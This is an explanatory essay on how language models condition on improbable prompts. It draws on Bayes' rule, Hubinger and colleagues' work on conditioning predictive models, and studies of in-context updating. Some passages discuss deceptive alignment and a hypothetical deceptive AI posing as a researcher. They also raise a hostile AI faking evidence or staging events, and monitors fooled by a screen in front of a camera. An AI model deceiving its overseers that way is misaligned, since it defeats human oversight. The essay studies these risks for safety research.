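# What text predictors infer from improbable or counterfactual prompts

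## Text predictors and the idea of conditioning them

A language model trained only to predict text will continue any document, including one that cannot exist yet. Suppose a researcher gives such a model the top of a page from the Alignment Forum, a website where people discuss how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. The page has a title, an author's name and a date in 2050, and the model writes the rest. The prompt does not determine whether the result will be a forecast of what people in the field will be writing by 2050 or what a person today would write while pretending to live in 2050, with today's jargon and worries.

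Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss a request of this kind in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which examines whether people could get safe and useful work from a text predictor by choosing the text it continues. The forum page may contain research that nobody has done yet if it is a real forecast, but a pastiche only shows the researcher how people in the 2020s imagine 2050.

### What a predictor learns

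Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, using an enormous collection of documents, so that the tokens that actually came next get more probability. These adjustments are meant to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token.

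Predicting text is a simple task, but doing it well takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. Continuing it correctly requires some grasp of multiplication. Continuing a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires some model of what each of them wants and knows.

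A model that has had only this training (pre-training) is a base model. It answers a question only if an answer would probably come next in the text. If the question looks like the first line of an exam paper, the model may continue with more questions.

A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. People can also get a rough assistant from a base model by prompting alone. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt made up of fourteen conversations in which the assistant behaves well. A model given this prompt is still a pure predictor, and the fourteen conversations make a helpful reply the likely continuation of the fifteenth. Whether a chat model is still best understood as a predictor is less settled. Marks and colleagues argue that the further training mostly refines one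 of the many characters the base model could already write, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Hubinger and colleagues were similarly unsure about models trained on human feedback. Nearly all the AI products people use today are chat models, so a finding about base models may not apply to them.

Both kinds have a training cutoff, the date after which their training data contain little or nothing. The cutoff affects even a base model's grammar. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that the year at which 13 base models stop preferring the past tense is, on average, within about ten months of the cutoff. A model with a 2023 cutoff was trained on many pages about 2050, such as novels, climate projections and pension advice, but none written in 2050.

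### A prompt as a condition

A base model defines a probability for every possible text. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. A prompt fixes the opening of the text and leaves the rest open. In probability theory this is conditioning, and its definition is a ratio:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The ratio is defined whenever the prompt has a nonzero probability, however small, so a predictor can always produce some continuation of a strange prompt. Hubinger and colleagues use "conditioning" more broadly, for any method of restricting the model's original distribution, including some kinds of further training, though prompts are the main case.

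What does a prompt imply about the document around it? The tool for this is Bayes' rule, most conveniently in its odds form. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does:

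odds(H | E) = odds(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose one document in 1,000 in a training collection is a medical case report, so the odds that a random document is one are 1 to 999. Suppose also that the words "The patient presented with" open one case report in 50, but only one in 500,000 of all other documents. The likelihood ratio is 1/50 divided by 1/500,000, or 10,000. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives 10,000 to 999, or roughly ten to one. After those four words, a good predictor should therefore put about 91% of its probability on the document being a case report, and weight its predictions of the next words accordingly.

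The odds don't depend on how rare the opening is overall. If those four words were a thousand times rarer both in case reports and everywhere else, the odds would still be ten to one. An improbable prompt therefore moves a predictor towards whichever hypothesis makes the prompt *least* improbable, which may not be the one the writer had in mind.

### The world behind the text

Hubinger and colleagues propose that a predictor's hypotheses are about the world, not only about the genre of a document, as in the medical example. They think of the predictor as having hidden states that represent aspects of the world it never observes directly, such as who is alive, what a researcher has been working on, or whether there was an earthquake. The predictor must also represent how those states lead to text. People write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, a developer's software collects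 and filters part of it, and another program splits the result into tokens. Hubinger and colleagues call this data-collection process the model's "camera", because it does for a language model what a lens and a sensor do for a system that predicts video.

A predictor models how states of the world produce text through the camera. When conditioned on a text, it works backwards to the states of the world that would most probably have produced it, then predicts what else the camera would record if those states held. The authors offer this as a way of thinking about what a predictor computes, and don't claim to have found such a mechanism inside one. They also list several rival accounts, including that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics.

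A condition about a later time also changes what the model should predict about earlier ones. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, for example, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. What the model infers also depends on the information it already has. In another of the paper's examples, the condition is that Evan Hubinger moves out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that he wanted to be near family, but one with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake.

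A video predictor receives its frames in order, but a language model's training documents come from many years in no strict order. So the date a document was collected is one more hidden state for the model to estimate. This makes the forum page from 2050 hard, since a model may or may not allow for data collection continuing until then.

Hubinger and colleagues take the camera metaphor from earlier work by Christiano and others on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has inferred about the world when its outputs only predict what its sensors will record. Suppose a model predicts the footage from a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. In one possible future, the diamond stays where it is. In another, a thief takes it and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens. The footage is the same in both, so anyone who asks the model for futures in which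 *the camera shows a diamond* will get some of each. There is no way to ask only for futures in which *the diamond is there* through the camera alone.

The only available conditions say that a certain text or image was observed. These are called observation conditionals, and every prompt is one. A prompt can establish that a news report of a ceasefire exists, but this is evidence of the ceasefire itself only to the extent that such reports tend to be true. Often the prompt establishes even less. The words "New York Times" at the top of a page are weaker evidence than the page's actual presence at nytimes.com, and it is hard to condition an ordinary model on that presence. Training on documents labeled with their date and web address would help, but a label is also just something observed, and someone could have faked it.

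In a small demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had already had some training on human feedback, with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that unfortunately no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research organization, the model wrote an introduction to a report presenting a full solution. The second prompt plainly changed what kind of document the model was predicting. But the researchers note that they only got text written as if it solved alignment, and they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt to solve it.

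### Why use a predictor, and why ask it for unlikely things

Conditioning a predictor appealed to researchers because it seemed safer than building an agent. In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on some goal, and the fear is that a capable agent with the wrong goal would work against the people using it. A predictor need not have such a goal. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post from July 2022, illustrates the difference with paperclips. Given a condition that calls for a great many paperclips, a predictor describes someone buying them at a shop, because that is the most likely way for it to happen. With an optimizer, the fear is that it would turn everything it can reach into paperclips. A predictor favors likely outcomes, and catastrophic ways of meeting a modest request are usually unlikely.

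Hubinger and colleagues add two arguments. The first is that a pure predictor is what they call myopic: it makes each output the best prediction it can, and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. It therefore has no reason to seize computers to improve its predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would seize them.

The other argument is about which goals training is likely to produce. The worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal and performs well in training only as a means to it. The paper argues that this becomes likely when the goal developers intend is complicated, because training may then more easily find a simple long-term goal combined with a good understanding of the training process. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that understands the world perfectly, but "predict the next token" is very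 simple once the model has a world model, so deception loses most of its advantage. The paper acknowledges a gap in this argument, which is that the model must also learn what its "camera" is, meaning the process that collects its data, and there are many ways to extend that process to situations that training never covered.

Later evidence supports them on this last point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger judges that training on pure prediction has kept producing predictors rather than agents through a large increase in scale, and lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe from that source from 5–10% to 1–5%. Hubinger is more worried about training that rewards models for results they bring about in the world over long periods. A predictor's *output* can still be unsafe, because even a perfectly honest prediction of what a hostile AI would write is,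 for practical purposes, text by a hostile AI. This is why Hubinger and colleagues want to predict the work of humans.

A predictor of human work produces what humans would plausibly write, which for a hard open problem is another inconclusive paper. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a September 2022 post written under Hubinger's mentorship, argues that getting research much better than our world is on course to produce therefore requires asking for unlikely scenarios. It suggests making up evidence for the scenario and putting it in the prompt. For a world that had united behind alignment research, the prompt would contain invented press statements, news articles and research publications from that world, and end with the title of a survey covering ten years of the resulting work.

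In *Conditioning Generative Models* (June 2022), Jermyn considered what one could do with a predictor that stayed accurate whatever one conditioned it on. The prompt for a scheme called "Patient Research" describes a world that bans research into more capable machine learning in 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its GDP on the alignment problem. These policies last two thousand years, and although people sometimes break the ban, nobody builds a system with human-level abilities. In 4000, researchers publish a textbook with proofs that its methods work, and over the next century others check it both by machine and by hand. The prompt ends where the textbook's contents should begin.

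The ban is meant to keep a dangerous AI from being the textbook's author, and the two millennia give human researchers time to succeed. Jermyn knew that this world was improbable, and explained that nobody knows how to specify a probable one in any detail. As a safeguard, one could sample several textbooks from slightly different histories and compare them.

The same post has a smaller example that illustrates the likelihood ratio. A prompt introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", who then answers questions well. Alice may be what the prompt says, an overconfident human who got lucky, or a deceptive AI playing along. Jermyn proposes adding 132 theorems that Alice has proved, with the proofs. Overconfident humans rarely have such a record, so that hypothesis becomes less likely. A deceptive AI could prove the theorems just as easily, so the addition doesn't help rule one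 out. To test for a deceptive AI, Jermyn suggests describing a world in which a hostile AI would gain by revealing itself, and then checking whether Alice does.

*Conditioning Generative Models* acknowledges that much depends on assuming a predictor that can handle any condition. It also lists the ban and the textbook under the heading "Observations", as though the model could take them as given. A real base model would only get a page of text asserting them. That is much weaker evidence, because a page about the year 4000 has more obvious explanations than having been written in that year.

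Within a month Jermyn published a more cautious version that no longer tried to change the past, because a model might not apply an altered history consistently. If conditioned on the industrial revolution never having happened, it might still produce aeroplanes because its training data are full of them. In the new version, conditions could concern only the time after the training data end and should stay close to the world as it is. One could ask for the next five years of the Alignment Forum, for five years in which researchers spent more of their time on the problems that seem most important, or for a later post on what they wished they had done instead. To allow more time before anyone builds a dangerous AI, one could add that the United States has banned the export of designs for machine-learning chips, which would set manufacturing back by a few years. Jermyn thought this condition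 mild because the country has a long history of misguided protectionism, so another case would need little special explanation.

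## What an improbable text is evidence for

A textbook from the year 4000 needs much more explaining than a text about a ban on exporting chip designs. Given either text, a predictor has to spread its probability over different explanations of how the text came to exist, and that distribution determines what it writes next. The possible explanations depend partly on what is odd about the text.

### Three kinds of improbable condition

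The export ban is improbable, but nothing in the training data rules it out. The intended world (the situation the writer of the prompt wants the model to treat as real) therefore already has some probability, and the prompt only has to raise that probability. The same is true of a headline next month announcing that researchers have solved AI alignment.

Other conditions contradict the model's training data. Hubinger and colleagues consider telling a model trained on data up to 2022 that there was a nuclear war in 2020. Its training data include two years of later writing by people who had plainly not lived through one. The model might respond as intended and predict what the world would be like after such a war. It might also infer that the story is fiction, or that a hostile AI has tampered with the past. Hubinger and colleagues don't say which of these a model would favor. For a model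 whose data end in 2019, the same war would be merely improbable, so whether a prompt contradicts the data or is only improbable depends on when the data end as well as on the prompt's wording.

English can mark a supposition as untrue with "if ... were". *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tested whether language models are sensitive to this. The models could set aside their knowledge of the world when a sentence supposed something different, but most of them seemed to be responding to single words. For example, the word "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" a likely continuation, which is right if the vegetarians are real but wrong if the text only supposes them and then describes the actual world. Only GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, treated the two cases very differently. All these models are now old, but the result suggests that a model can go along with a strange premise simply by using words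 associated with it, without inferring anything about the world.

A text can also contradict itself. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics, which a model might interpret as a scene from an animated film. A written equivalent would be a news report in which the same minister resigns for the first time on two different days. Such a text can't be true in any world, so it must contain an invention or a mistake.

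### Where the text might have come from

Suppose a page begins with the headline "Researchers solve AI alignment problem". There are at least seven explanations:

- Researchers solved the problem, and a journalist reported it.
- The report is true but comes from the future, later than everything else in the model's training data.
- Somebody wrote it as fiction or parody. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' Day post as well as a serious prompt.
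- Somebody sincerely believes it and is wrong, like the overconfident version of Jermyn's Alice.
- Somebody wrote it as a prompt or a test, to see what a model would do with it.
- An AI wrote it.
- A hostile AI arranged for the announcement to appear, so the world behind the text is a manipulated one.

These explanations overlap, since an AI can write a parody and a novelist can write a prompt. The differences matter to the person using the model because each explanation leads to a different continuation. A true report would go on to describe the method, a mistaken report would describe a flawed one, and a parody would include jokes. If the page is a prompt, the next line may be another instruction. In the oddest case, the model infers that it wrote the text itself. Hubinger and colleagues note that almost any continuation then counts as a good prediction, because whatever the model writes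 is what it would have written.

Prompt writers can easily overlook the fictional explanation because they are thinking about the world they want to describe. In an example from *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and the prompt introduces an excerpt from "the last public broadcast before the asteroid struck". The post predicts that a powerful model would infer how society would have changed by then and how long before the impact the broadcasts would stop. But "struck" is in the past tense, so somebody must have survived to introduce the excerpt, and in existing writing that person is usually a character in a novel.

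### The headline in numbers

Bayes' rule works for several explanations at once. Each explanation's probability given the text is its prior probability times the chance that it would produce the text, divided by the total of these products for all the explanations. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured from any training collection, and cover only four of the explanations to keep the sum short.

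| Source of the page | Prior | Chance that such a page has the headline | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-reporting source | 0.90 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000009 | 5.6% |
| Fiction | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000005 | 31% |
| Prompt | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 62.5% |
| Text from the future | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.6% |

A rare source can be the more likely origin of a text when the common source almost never produces it. In this example, true-reporting sources start out 90 times as common as prompts, but a prompt is 1,000 times as likely to contain the headline. The headline is therefore about eleven times as likely to have come from a prompt. The priors add up to 0.961, and the example assumes that the remaining documents never have this headline.

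A base model can give weight to several explanations of a text at once. If its predictions matched these numbers exactly, about one continuation in eighteen would read like a true report, and most of the others like prompts or stories. The opening words of each continuation then become evidence too, so one that starts as a parody will probably stay a parody.

These results depend on the made-up numbers. If prompts were a hundred times rarer, as they might be in a collection gathered before many people used language models, the posterior would be 82% for fiction and still only 15% for the true report. For the true report to become the most likely explanation, it would need a higher chance of producing the headline. If that chance were one in 10,000, which might be realistic if alignment had been solved and newspapers were covering it widely, the true report's posterior would be 86%.

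Philosophers have argued about the same sum since David Hume's essay on miracles in 1748. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on miracles, gives one reading of this in modern terms. If the event would almost certainly have led to the report, then

odds that the event happened, given the report ≈ P(event) / P(report | no event)

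On this reading, one should believe the report when the event was more probable to begin with than the report's appearing anyway.

Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, describes a newspaper that reports the result of a daily draw with four possible results. Whichever result is drawn, the newspaper reports it correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are split evenly among the other three. The most common result is a million times as likely as the rarest. A report of the most common result is true 99.99% of the time, but a report of the rarest is true less than 0.01% of the time, because nearly all such reports are mistakes made on days when the most common result came up.

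A predictor should not distrust every improbable statement. Millican's next example is a lottery with 1,000 tickets, where a newspaper clerk records the winning number correctly 99% of the time and otherwise writes another number at random. Suppose the paper reports that ticket 297 won. That ticket had a one in 1,000 chance of winning, well below the clerk's 1% error rate, but the report is still 99% likely to be true. The clerk's mistakes are spread over all the tickets, so very few of them produce 297.

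The exact wording of almost any news story is far less probable than a lottery win, but this doesn't make the story suspicious, because novelists and pranksters are no more likely than reporters to write those words. A headline announcing that AI alignment has been solved is more suspicious because novelists and pranksters have reasons to invent it.

Making a prompt more impressive can strengthen the evidence that it is fiction. E. T. Jaynes, in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), discusses an experiment on extrasensory perception (ESP) in which researchers collected 37,100 guesses from a Mrs Stewart. Her results were extremely improbable if she was guessing by chance. But a reader who initially thinks trickery more likely than ESP will see such results as evidence of trickery, and more sensational results as stronger evidence of it. Similarly, adding a Nobel Prize to the headline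 in a prompt makes the headline even rarer in honest newspapers but hardly rarer in fiction.

### What the model already knows

In the example of Evan Hubinger leaving the Bay Area, the better-informed model might infer an earthquake. Hubinger and colleagues chose an earthquake because even a very advanced predictor could not have predicted one. A model with detailed knowledge of someone's job, friends and plans has already ruled out most of the ordinary reasons for moving. If the person moves anyway, the model assigns more of the probability to events that nobody could have foreseen.

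Better knowledge can therefore lead to stranger inferences from the same sentence. It also means that the person writing the prompt may misjudge how improbable a condition is. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model with a very good understanding of international politics might assign an extremely low probability to a major nuclear war, while the people prompting it consider war a fairly ordinary risk.

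### Who could have written it

Hubinger and colleagues ask what a predictor should infer from an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation was that two exceptional humans had played it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. Even if the moves were identical, the inference would differ because the population of players able to make them had changed, and so had the prior. They expect the same to happen with other kinds of work. As AI improves, a condition calling for outstanding output will increasingly suggest an AI author. They propose showing a model an expert's and an amateur's attempt at the same task and asking which one an AI produced.

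Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found evidence that a text predictor estimates chess players' skill from their moves. Karvonen trained small language models only to predict the next character in text records of 16 million human games from Lichess, then trained a simple classifier to read the players' skill from the larger model's internal activity. The classifier distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% for a model with random weights.

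Karvonen had this model play against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. The model won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 randomly chosen moves. One possible explanation is that random openings look like beginners' play, so the model predicted the moves a beginner would make next. To test this, Karvonen found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates strong players' games from weak players' and shifted the activity towards the strong end. The model's win rate after random openings rose to 43.2%.

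About half of the lost performance came back, so the model had been able to play better than it did. The same intervention added less than three points from the normal starting position, which fits the idea that the random openings had lowered the model's estimate of the players. But Karvonen's explanation for that small gain is that the average player in the training data was already stronger than the model, which left it little room to improve. The rest of the loss may be because the model is worse at positions it has rarely seen. Even so, this is a rare case in which a researcher could change what seems to be a predictor's estimate of the author and see its predictions change as a result.

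There is weaker evidence that a language model infers an AI author from ordinary prose. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early version of GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI" and had it write an essay, always taking the most probable next token. The essay is bland: it warns of mass unemployment, mentions that AI might control people's thoughts, and calls the future "both exciting and uncertain". When the researchers had the model complete "This article was written by", it wrote "an AI writer". They concluded that by the end of the essay, the model put most of its probability on an AI author.

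They also give reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this model further to follow instructions, which may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI. When the same sentence came directly after the title, the model completed it with "Sophia", which isn't clearly a human answer because a well-known humanoid robot has that name. The essay may have changed the model's estimate, or a line about authorship at the end of an article may occur mostly when the author is an AI. The researchers got different outputs when they tried again later, so the model must have changed. And taking the top token at each step shows only that each token in "an AI writer" was more probable than any single alternative. The whole phrase could still have had a probability well under half.

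### A textbook in seven dimensions

To find out how a model handles a text that conflicts with its knowledge, one needs a subject in which the right answer is known. Hubinger and colleagues suggest taking an excerpt from a textbook on electromagnetism that the model saw in training, and changing the number of spatial dimensions to seven. They list four things the model might do next:

- write science fiction
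- continue the original textbook as if nothing had changed
- write correct physics for seven dimensions
- do something else

Each of the named outcomes corresponds to a different explanation of the page. The first is that the page is a story, the second is that "seven" is an error, and the third is that the condition is meant literally. A reader could tell them apart from a single formula. In three dimensions, the electric field around a point charge falls with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance it is 1/4 as strong. In seven dimensions it falls with the sixth power, so at twice the distance it is 1/64 as strong. A model that writes "seven" in one sentence and gives the inverse-square law in the next is reproducing a textbook from its training data.

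The expected outcome depends on how thoroughly the experimenter edits the excerpt. If only one word changes and the old formulas stay, the page contradicts itself, and a misprint explains that very well. If every formula is correct for seven dimensions, somebody has evidently worked them out, which a misprint can't explain. But if the prose still matches the famous textbook sentence for sentence, an independent author is unlikely to have written it. Hubinger and colleagues propose varying the distance between the prompt and the nearest text in the training data to see how the predictions change.

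The fourth outcome covers explanations the experimenter hasn't thought of. For example, physicists write about extra dimensions, so the model might continue with a survey of such theories, which would be neither fiction nor the original book.

### A slightly different world

The headline calculation treats the true report as a single hypothesis, although the report could be true in many worlds. Hubinger and colleagues use this point to answer their own worry that an improbable condition will lead a model to give weight to very strange explanations. Given outstanding alignment research dated today, the model may infer that the world also differs in ways the prompt didn't mention, and that research is further along. This would keep the scenario's probability from falling below some level, and so limit how weird the predictions become.

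The same illustrative numbers show how the floor works. Suppose the model gives a probability of one in 1,000 to research being that far along, and that in such a world one honest page in 1,000 has the headline. Their product is the one in 1,000,000 in the table, so a true report comes only from a world where research is ahead. If the model instead gave that world a probability of one in 100, the true report's posterior would rise from 5.6% to 37%, close behind the prompt at 41%.

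For a condition about the present, though, a well-informed model has learned roughly how far alignment research has progressed. The milder world contradicts this, so the prior for that world may be far below one in 1,000. The reply is stronger for conditions about the future, or about subjects the training data barely cover.

Large deviations theory is the part of probability theory that deals with such questions. Nautilus' *How to Build a Probability Microscope* describes it as identifying the "least unlikely ways" for a very unlikely thing to happen. Extreme events often come from several slightly odd ones occurring together, which favors the milder world, in which alignment research got somewhat more money, a few more good people and a lucky idea. But the article also warns that people underestimate the chance of unusual events when they consider only the most ordinary-looking ways they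 could happen.

A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* gave a similar warning about Jermyn's two-thousand-year histories. If little of a future's probability comes from the world as we know it, more will come from other pasts that the model can't rule out. Some of these are harmless, such as one in which a powerful religion distrusts computers. The commenter suspected that in most of them, an AI is already in control and staging the strange events, which makes them dangerous. Someone replied by asking why that should be more likely than people happening to do something strange.

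## How closely a model's response to a prompt follows Bayes' rule

The calculation for the alignment headline assumed a predictor that weighs explanations. The claim that real language models do this could mean at least three things. The first is that a model's predictions change with new evidence by the amounts Bayes' rule requires. The second is that the model's internal activity represents a probability for each hidden state, such as "this page is a parody". The third is that the model has one unified picture of the world, from which all its predictions about a document follow. The first does not imply the second, because a large enough table of memorized answers could give perfect outputs without containing any beliefs. The second does not imply the third, because a model could keep track of a document's genre without connecting the genre to anything else it has learned.

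Hubinger and colleagues describe their predictor as a sort of Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Hubinger does not expect a model to contain a literal one, so their argument depends mostly on the model's outputs. The internals still matter because they affect whether the outputs stay right when a prompt is unlike anything in training.

### Inferring the task from an unnatural prompt

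In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In their example, the prompt describes Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". The prompt is improbable text because biographies usually go from a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

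In the theory, every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, which governs how its words follow one another. A model that predicts these documents perfectly has to average over the concepts:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Each example in the prompt multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a likelihood ratio. If each example is half as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. The unnatural joins between examples are also evidence, and may favor the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept outweighs the wrong one as examples accumulate, provided that the average example favors the right concept by more than the joins can favor the wrong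 one.

So a very improbable prompt can still lead to the right inference. But the proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, that the documents come from a simple family of random processes, and that the right concept was among those in training. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. A textbook from the year 4000 may well violate the last assumption. The theory also does not account for a result from Xie and colleagues' own experiments with artificial text, in which larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same training loss.

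### Small networks and the exact answer

With artificial data, researchers can calculate what a perfect Bayesian would predict. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) compared such predictions with those of small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained one network on flips of coins that came up "one" either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on flips of coins with every possible bias. When both predicted 256 flips of a 20% or 80% coin, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower. The difference was 2.290 bits for two exact Bayesian predictors, each with the same background knowledge as the corresponding network.

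Another of their tests is closer to the problem of strange prompts. Each token stood for a pair of symbols from two independent sequences, and the network learned to use this structure. The researchers then scrambled the labels, so the source was unlike any in training. A Bayesian predictor that considers only the training family can never find the true source, however much data it gets, so it settles on the source in that family that fits best. In theory, this should cause a lasting extra loss of 2.237 bits per token. The network's extra loss was 2.309 bits per token after 1,024 tokens.

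If language models behave like this, adding text to a prompt won't help when the intended world is not among the explanations the model can represent. But these were small networks with one clean family of sources, and a language model can represent a far wider range of explanations.

That range also depends on the network. When Feder and Urbanke hid the pairing of symbols and changed it for each sequence, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing. Eight-layer networks with more training predicted nearly as well as possible.

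### Coin flips in ordinary language models

Models trained on ordinary text follow Bayes' rule less closely. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested several small base and chat models. Before seeing any flips, all the models favored heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, the base models largely ignored the statement and kept giving heads a probability of about 60–80%. The chat models did somewhat better. A list of past flips had much more effect. Three flips clearly improved the predictions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, although even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's actual odds.

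This result suggests that asserting a condition in a prompt may not be enough to establish it. The result isn't clearly a failure of *text* prediction, however, because few people who write such an assertion go on to give an honest record of coin flips.

Gupta and colleagues also switched coins halfway through, from one that landed on heads 75% of the time to one that did so 25% of the time. Bayesian updating with forgetting described the models' predictions best. At each flip, this method multiplies the weight of all the earlier evidence by a number γ (gamma) before adding the new flip, so ordinary updating has γ = 1. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the chat version. The total weight of the remembered flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is about eight flips for the base model and two for the chat model. For Mistral 7B, this limit was lower for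 the base model (about three flips) than for the chat model (about eleven).

The researchers attribute most of the errors to poor starting probabilities, and they don't claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian. Their explanation seems incomplete for a model that retains only two flips' worth of evidence. However, a Bayesian who expected the coin to change would also discount old flips, and the coin did change in this test.

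*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 flips of a coin whose bias stayed the same, giving them one flip per message. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability that the next flip is heads, after h heads in n flips, is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so 15 heads in 20 flips gives 73%. Smaller models' estimates were often too close to 50%, while larger models' were often too close to 0% or 100%.

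Samanta and colleagues also had models infer which of four types of film viewer had produced a series of ratings, then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably make better predictions. By analogy, a model could correctly infer that a page is a parody and still give poor probabilities for its next line.

### The martingale test

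Another test checks a model's predictions against each other. Someone who expects to become more confident tomorrow should be more confident already, so today's average forecast of tomorrow's belief must equal today's belief. Suppose that every bias of a coin is equally likely and the first two flips are heads. By the formula above, the next flip has a 3/4 chance of being heads. If it is heads, the probability for the flip after that rises to 4/5, and if it is tails, the probability falls to 3/5. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is where it started:

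3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4

This is the martingale property. If a model instead moved to 9/10 after heads and 3/5 after tails, the average would be 82.5%. Such a model would, on average, become more confident of heads after making up one more flip itself, even though it had received no new evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models 50 coin flips, had them write 25 or 100 more, and checked for drift. Most models passed over 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent over 100. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with invented records of patients' symptoms and diseases. The paper concludes that its results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

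The results of Falck and colleagues rule out only that the models they tested follow Bayes' rule while assuming that every flip comes from one unchanging coin. A base model's probabilities for whole texts are always consistent with each other, because each is a product of next-token probabilities. Its probability that the 150th flip is heads is therefore already an average over everything it might write before then. The test checks whether this probability equals the one for the 51st flip, as it must if both come from one unchanging coin. A model that allows for a change of coin, or for the list turning into some other kind of text, can fail the test while updating perfectly on its own assumptions. Falck and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that the model has a small chance of departing from the task at each step. If that chance were 1%, a departure would occur in 22% of 25-flip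 runs and 63% of 100-flip runs. They kept their runs short and removed outliers for this reason.

Failing the test undermines some uses of a model. In the paper's example, a drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions for a patient depend on how many imaginary patients it has already generated, the company can't trust the total or treat the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. A long continuation of a prompt may also drift away from the kind of document the prompt began. But the headline calculation needs only the weaker claim that a prompt moves probability towards the kinds of document likely to contain it, and a failed test does not refute that. Passing the test also proves little, since a model that gives heads a 70% chance regardless of the prompt will pass perfectly.

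Drift can also fade as a model keeps answering. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then steadied, which is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property to hold. Starting the list of earlier answers with five that were sampled separately removed most of the drift.

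### Beliefs inside the network

Researchers use hidden Markov models to look for beliefs inside a network. These models are imaginary machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign a probability of 2/3 to it being the fixed 1 and 1/3 to it being the random bit. If the next token is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random bit, so a 0 must follow. The reader's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state.

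Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token. For example, before reading anything, the reader should expect a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. After "1, 0", 0 and 1 are again equally likely, but now the reader will know the machine's position after one more token.

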